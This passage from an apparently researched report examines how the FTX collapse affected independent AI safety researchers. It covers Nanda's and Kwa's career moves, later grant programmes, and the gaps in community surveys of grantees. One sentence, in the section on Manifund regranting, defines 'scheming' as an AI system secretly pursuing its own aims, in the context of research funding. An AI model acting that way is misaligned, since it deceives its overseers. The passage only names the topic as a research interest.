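FTX's collapse may have influenced Nanda's decision to join DeepMind. He lost a grant in November and had a permanent job by about February, and a salary must have looked more attractive after a funder had collapsed. But he had interned at DeepMind and been an employee at Anthropic before he depended on FTX, so a company could easily have hired him anyway. He may also have been talking to DeepMind before the collapse, since hiring takes time and the date he accepted the offer is not public.

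Open Philanthropy's grant is further evidence that he was not forced out of independent work, but the strength of that evidence depends on the grant's date, which is unknown. He chose DeepMind when he could have carried on alone if the money came before he accepted the job, but if it came afterwards, he may have accepted without knowing whether anyone would pay him for the previous months. In either case, the collapse could have brought his move forward, but it was probably not the main cause.

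Kwa's three-month grant had probably run out before FTX failed. If he had started by the date of the fund's report, 30 June 2022, the grant ended by the end of September. He could still have lost the chance of a renewal, which might have made a contract at MIRI more appealing if he had not already started there. He moved to METR and OpenAI much later, after holding other positions, and there is no good reason to attribute those moves to FTX.

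A comparison with people on other grants also suggests that many independent researchers would have looked for jobs anyway. The LTFF's grants from before the collapse, in Bergal's report, include several that paid for a limited period of preparation:

- In June 2022 an anonymous person received $110,000 for a year of study to prepare for "an impactful job in the field".
- In the same month Conor McGlynn received $17,220 to build skills in AI governance before starting a doctorate at Harvard.
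- In September another anonymous person received $33,000 to prepare for an engineering or research role.

While FTX was still paying grants, these researchers were already planning to give up independent work. If they took jobs in 2023, someone looking only at the dates could easily mistake the move for a reaction to the collapse.

Demand for researchers was growing too. In 2023, Nanda agreed with his interviewer that about five people had been working on mechanistic interpretability when he started, and estimated that the number had since grown to 30 to 50. In the later 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said it was in the hundreds. A field growing that fast needs people to lead teams, and someone with two or three years of experience is already senior. Nanda attributed most of his success to luck and joining early.

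Others stayed independent through the shortage. In March 2023 the LTFF gave Nicholas Kees Dupuis $120,000 for a year of research on using language models to help with alignment. The following month it approved $220,000 for a year of work by Alexander Turner, though it had not yet paid him when the report came out. Neither grant has a known link to FTX, but they show that a researcher with a strong record could still get a year of funding. The collapse therefore did not by itself force such researchers to join companies. Those with weaker records had fewer choices, and their next jobs are the hardest to trace.

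### The case that the field lost something

An independent researcher can follow an idea that no employer believes in. Habryka, who assessed Turner's grant for the LTFF, for example, strongly disagreed with the direction of Turner's research. He still thought Turner's grants were among the best the fund had made in recent years, because the work was good and had shown him to be at least partly wrong. A manager with a research agenda to deliver would find it harder to pay someone for a year to pursue a direction the manager disagreed with. If people like Turner take jobs because grants are scarce, the field may test fewer unpopular ideas.

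The other worry is that researchers come to depend on the companies whose systems they study. Kwa's 2026 posts show him moving into that position, although FTX probably had nothing to do with the move. In July, he argued in the piece on METR's website that AI had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Two months later, he was sharing OpenAI's own account of how AI was speeding up its research. He can presumably see much better data now, but his employer has a stake in what he concludes and some control over what he can publish. METR has less at stake in such estimates because it does not sell AI models.

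Independent researchers also lacked access to DeepMind's private models. At Anthropic, Nanda had helped to find "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect when a sequence is repeating and predict that it will continue. If "Neel Nanda" has already appeared in a text, they help the model predict "Nanda" after the next "Neel". The original work covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At DeepMind, he also found induction heads in Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla was not open to the public, so an independent researcher could not have made or checked this observation.

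### The case that the moves were a gain

Nanda named access to private models and large amounts of computing power as the main benefits of doing alignment research at a company. He thought these were much less important for mechanistic interpretability than for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. He thought scalable oversight researchers could not do their work without the most capable models. Interpretability researchers can learn a lot from small or openly available models, as his modular addition project showed. He was also keen for his team to use open models where possible so that it could publish more freely, which partly addresses the worry about secrecy.

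A mentor may matter more than computing power. Nanda thought that when Anthropic offered him a job, he had badly underrated the chance to learn from Olah. He got positive feedback there on a real research contribution before he led a project alone. This order is hard to reproduce on grants, because someone who starts out independent has nobody whose job is to correct them. SERI MATS, later called MATS, could fill that gap for only a few months. Caleb Parikh, another LTFF manager, noted that MATS gave its fellows fewer natural routes into a managed position than an internship would. Many went on to independent projects with LTFF money, some perhaps because independent work was available rather than because they wanted it.

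Nanda also kept helping people outside DeepMind after he joined it. By the time of his 80,000 Hours interview, he had mentored about 50 people over four years, in recent years mainly through MATS. Wiblin thought seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies and several others had important roles in government or regulation. A salary made it easier for Nanda to spend time on other people's projects, though some of this mentoring might have happened without DeepMind.

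The short length of grants was a bigger problem than the pay. Kwa's grant paid $12,500 a month, equivalent to $150,000 a year, a good income for a junior researcher. But it lasted three months, so he would have had to start looking for the next grant or job almost at once. An employee can take on a project that may fail after a year, but someone with a three-month grant needs results that will persuade a funder by the end of the second month.

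The case that taking a job was a gain is stronger for Nanda, who had already shown what he could do alone and went on to lead a team while continuing to train outsiders. It is less clear whether the field as a whole gained, because nobody can judge how good the research that people gave up when they took jobs would have been.

### Independent researchers in 2025 and 2026

Nanda now funds other researchers much as the Future Fund did. He is a regrantor on Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects publicly. His recent grants include $5,400 and $15,000 for interpretability research in the first half of 2026, and $19,200 for a MATS project. Manifund avoids two weaknesses of the FTX scheme by publishing regrantors' names and balances, so grantees can see who is paying and whether money is available. Nanda's page showed $69,225 left to give.

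These grants are small, however. The $15,000 one was for work from February to June, or $3,000 a month if it supported one person. That is about a quarter of Kwa's monthly rate in 2022. The comparison is rough because other donors may have contributed, but a researcher in an expensive city could hardly live on $3,000 a month alone.

Money meant for individuals sometimes goes to organizations instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who had received LTFF grants in his own name in 2022, later became a Manifund regrantor. He wanted to support individuals researching scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, but he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining regranting budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure. He acknowledged that he had meant the money for something else, but thought Lightcone's venue in Berkeley was worth supporting.

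Larger programmes have also opened, but they are harder for an unknown individual to use. *Grantmaking*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a scheme for academics and independent researchers, with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI considered only people nominated by established experts because it could not assess more candidates, though it planned to invite open applications. A newcomer therefore needed to know the right person, as with the Future Fund's regrantors.

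The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and partners, is bigger still. It has £27 million in total and has announced its first 60 awards. Even if about half the money is for later rounds, those awards would average more than £200,000. Grants of that size suit a research group better than a person who needs six months of living costs.

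Some researchers pay for their work themselves. Evan R. Murphy, a former Google software engineer in Vancouver, once described himself in his forum profile as an independent alignment researcher. By February 2025 he was a technical researcher with the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, and sat on the board of a Canadian AI safety organisation. In the same profile he wrote that his work was "currently self-funded", so the Berkeley role may have been unpaid. Another version of the profile lists the same projects but omits that statement, which may have been out of date.

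## What the community surveys measured and what they left out

Only a survey could show how common the experiences of Kettnaker, van Nostrand and Nanda were, and nobody seems to have surveyed FTX grantees. The nearest substitute is a set of questions about the collapse put to the wider EA community in December 2022. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them together with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences.

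### The December 2022 survey

Rethink Priorities' regular EA Survey was already open for 2022 when FTX failed. In early December, Rethink Priorities added a section on FTX and gave people who had already finished the survey a separate form with the new questions. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 1,312 people answered them, 1,012 in the main survey and 300 through the separate form.

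The two groups responded at very different rates. About 80% of people offered the FTX section in the main survey agreed to answer it, which implies some 1,260 people saw it. The main survey had 3,567 respondents, so roughly 2,300 must have finished before the section existed, and only about 13% of those later filled in the separate form. Strong feelings about FTX probably had the most influence on who answered in that second group.

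These results bear most directly on personal harm:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the EA community, out of 10 | Down 0.54 points since the start of November |
| Less likely to associate with EA publicly | 38% agreed |
| The crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term | 13% agreed |
| They expected it to substantially harm their mental health in the long term | 4% agreed |

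The measured fall in satisfaction depends on memory, because people had to recall in December how satisfied they had been at the start of November. A year later, Rethink Priorities matched some respondents to their earlier answers. These respondents recalled their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9 but had rated it 7.4 at the time, an error about as large as the fall itself.

The main survey gives firmer evidence because some people answered it before the collapse and others after. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* reports that average satisfaction was 7.26 in 2020 and 7.16 in 2022, and 6.95 among those who answered after the collapse. Less engaged people tend to answer later and to be less satisfied, which could explain some of the difference, but satisfaction fell over time at every level of engagement, so the decline was probably real, though small.

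The word "publicly" limits the second result, so the 38% is a poor measure of how many people left the movement and a worse one of how many left AI safety. An AI safety researcher could stop mentioning EA on a CV or at parties and keep the same project and funder.

The 13% comes to about 170 people, if everyone answered the question. This figure may leave out many who had a bad few weeks, because the statement referred to substantial harm. In a comment on CEA's *Announcing FTX Community Response Survey* (2022), a reader complained that some of the wording was so strong that they avoided the ends of the scale. The 4% is a forecast people made in December 2022, when few small grantees, if any, had received a letter from the FTX estate and many applicants for replacement money were still waiting for an answer.

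### Who reported more harm

More engaged members of the community were more likely to report short-term harm to their mental health, as were people who gave higher priority to a group of long-term risks that included AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Harm was still not the usual answer in either group, and few people in the whole sample reported it. The priority people gave to long-term risks was unrelated to the long-term harm they expected.

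Lost grants are one possible explanation for this. Much of the Future Fund's money supported work on these risks, so people who cared about them were more likely to have lost a grant. They were also more likely to know somebody at FTX or the fund, to have recommended the fund to friends, or to fear for the reputation of their field. Any of these could distress someone with a secure salary.

The link with engagement also has a simpler explanation, which is that people who spend more of their lives in a movement are more affected by it, whether or not it pays them. Sleegers and Moss asked about EA's effect on mental health in general, and found that more engaged people were more likely to report improvement and also more likely to report decline.

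People who gave more weight to long-term risks wanted less change in the community, had fewer concerns about it and were less likely to distance themselves from it. Low satisfaction with the community is a bad proxy for financial loss, because a researcher who had lost a grant could be in serious trouble, blame FTX alone and still think well of the movement, especially if she hoped another EA funder would help.

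### Why the results cannot show who lost money

The published results contain no question on lost income, unpaid grants or savings. This fits CEA's stated purpose for the survey, which was to learn how the crisis had affected people's views of the movement, its organisations and its leaders. CEA hoped for a "broad but shallow" understanding, and people who had already taken the main survey could finish the extra questions in under five minutes.

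Without a question identifying individual grantees, nobody can separate their answers from everyone else's, and there were too few of them to move the overall figures much. Suppose 60 of the 1,312 respondents had been individual grantees. If 36 of them and 135 of the other respondents had suffered substantial harm, the total would be 171 people, or 13%. The total would be the same if only eight grantees and 163 others had been harmed that badly. The rate among grantees would be 60% in the first case and 13% in the second. These breakdowns are invented, but they show how little readers can learn from the published 13% about people whose income had stopped.

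The respondents were neither a sample of grantees nor a random sample of the community. In the comments under Rethink Priorities' *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022), its author David Moss explained that random sampling is not really possible because no list of the community exists. Surveys of the general public reach very few members. In an American survey of about 6,000 people, only around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and Moss thought no more than three of those seemed to have any real engagement with it.

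The people hurt most by the collapse may have been especially keen to answer the survey, or they may have been less willing to answer or have already left the community. Rethink Priorities acknowledged both possibilities and could not say which effect was stronger. Before it added the FTX section, 83% of respondents had agreed to answer some other optional questions, and 80% later agreed to answer the FTX questions. The similar rates suggest that few people who were already taking the survey stopped because the subject was FTX. These figures don't cover people who never opened the survey.

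Grantees had reasons not to respond. A few employees of CEA and Rethink Priorities could see the raw answers, and respondents could log in to save time. That is normal for a survey, but a person who worried about FTX's lawyers might have preferred to leave no record. The questions were also open only in December, when some grantees were trying to replace their income before the end of the year. The number who didn't respond for these reasons is unknown.

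### The follow-up a year later

Rethink Priorities ran a smaller survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 and published the results in March 2024. By then, grantees would have known much more about what they had lost in the collapse. *Announcing surveys on community health, causes, and harassment* (2023) listed the survey's topics as satisfaction with the community, the allocation of resources between causes, and demographics. A separate questionnaire covered harassment and experiences related to gender. Lost grants and lost income were again not among the topics.

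The follow-up had 398 respondents. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, about 0.2 points lower than just after the collapse. Over the previous year, 39% had become less engaged with EA and 29% more engaged. Almost a third had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 15% had stopped promoting EA for a time. About 17 people (4.3%) had stopped working on EA projects altogether.

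Those 17 are the most interesting group here because they could include researchers who ran out of money and took ordinary jobs. They could also include people who lost faith in the movement or had a baby, and Rethink Priorities did not ask people why they made each change.

The survey invited respondents to explain any dissatisfaction with EA, and 304 of them wrote something. Staff sorted the answers into categories. The funding category included the shortage of money after FTX, but also complaints that a few donors had too much power and that funders communicated badly. A lost grant would have counted there only if the respondent gave it as a reason for being unhappy with EA. Of those 304 respondents, 13% named the FTX crisis as a very important reason, but they had not necessarily lost money because of it.

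In the main 2022 survey, 84.1% of respondents expected to still be involved in EA in three years, compared with 85.9% in the 2024 edition. Average satisfaction in 2024 was 7.11, close to its 2020 level. These figures may partly reflect real recovery, but the average can also rise because unhappy people leave and stop taking the survey. Sleegers and Moss warned that their own figures were probably too optimistic for this reason.

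### Surveys of AI safety researchers

Surveys of the AI safety field come closer to covering the affected researchers and grantees, but none found for this report included a question about funding lost in the FTX collapse.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports the largest of the community surveys. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, asked about 125 alignment researchers and 250 other members of the EA community about their personality, moral values and views on research. Its question on FTX was whether respondents thought the crisis reflected deeper problems with EA. The EA respondents divided almost evenly around the middle of the scale.

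AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and for the alignment survey only people with a current grant were eligible. Others could apparently still take part, since the donations it lists correspond to only 93 people. But the offer gave funded researchers more reason to answer than those whose funding had ended. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers had been in the field for two years or more, so most had arrived around the time of the Future Fund or after it. A question about FTX grants would have been irrelevant to many of them, and anyone who had left the field in early 2023 was unlikely to see the survey.

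In 2023, CEA staff sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. They answered questions about the skills the field lacked, its relationship with EA and the infrastructure it needed. The summary of what they thought was going badly includes "too much funding", although the LTFF put grants on hold that year for lack of money. Both can be true, because established organisations can have plenty of money while individuals have little. But a survey of people with jobs at such organisations was unlikely to reach researchers who had lost their only income.

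A much smaller survey, reported in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, let respondents identify themselves as independent researchers funded by a grant. It was about software, and only 22 people responded. They could choose more than one position, and gave 28 answers in total. A grantee survey would also need to allow multiple answers, because someone like Kettnaker could be both a student and dependent on a personal grant.

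### The student's estimate

Without survey data, the only estimate from a grantee is still what the unnamed student told Howcroft, that hundreds of students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. This is very weak evidence because it was based on online groups. People could join them because they had applied for a grant, worked for an organisation with one or wanted advice, and the same person may have belonged to several. The student's own grant was well outside the range, so their experience was of a different kind of award.

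"Hundreds" is best treated as one person's impression. Two hundred students with $30,000 each would have received $6 million. The fund could have afforded this, since it awarded about $28 million between June and September 2022, but there is no sign that it spent so much on students. The estimate is not a reliable basis for working out how many people lost their income, particularly since some of these students would have been paid in full before November.

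### What a grantee survey would have asked

A survey of grantees would have been easier to design than a survey of the EA community, because lists of grantees existed. The Future Fund had records of its awards, and Open Philanthropy had the names of everyone who applied for emergency help. Open Philanthropy's list would have missed people who worked on other causes or never applied, but it would have been a much better list to sample from than the readers of a forum.

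Open Philanthropy also collected some of the right information. Its application form asked for the total grant and for the amount "committed but not received yet". One applicant was unsure whether the total meant the sum they had requested or the sum they had been promised. They also could not tell whether the second figure meant money the fund still owed them or money they themselves owed to others, such as salaries. A useful survey would have separated these amounts and then asked about the consequences:

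1. How much had the fund promised you, how much had arrived by 11 November 2022, and how much of that had you spent?
2. What share of your income came from the grant, and how many months could you have lived without it?
3. Had you left a job, enrolled on a course, signed a lease or moved because of the grant? Which of these could you reverse, and at what cost?
4. Where did you apply for replacement money, how much did you ask for, how much did you get and how long did it take?
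5. Did you set aside or return any FTX money, and did the estate ask you for it?
6. What were you working on three months, one year and two years after the collapse? What had you planned to be doing by then?
7. Did losing the money harm your mental health, apart from any distress about the fraud itself?

The second half of question 6 would identify grantees who had always planned to leave independent research. Asking people who held LTFF grants of similar size in 2022 the same question would also help. If a quarter of the LTFF grantees and a third of the FTX grantees had left independent research within a year, the collapse might explain the difference of about eight percentage points, but not all of the FTX grantees' departures.

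A survey of grantees' finances would have been hard to time. In early 2023, grantees remembered the details but had reason to fear a lawsuit from the FTX estate. Most could have answered safely after the deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024, but by then they might have forgotten details of their budgets. A short anonymous survey in 2023 that asked for ranges instead of exact sums, followed by a longer one in 2025, would have solved most of this problem.

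Even a good survey would have been small. With 60 replies, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, assuming the people who replied were typical. Missing replies could cause a much larger error. Suppose the list had 200 names, 100 people replied, and 20 of those had left AI safety. The true share of leavers could be from 10%, if none of the others had left, to 60%, if all of them had. Looking up the current jobs of the 100 who did not reply would narrow that range more than adding any question to the survey.
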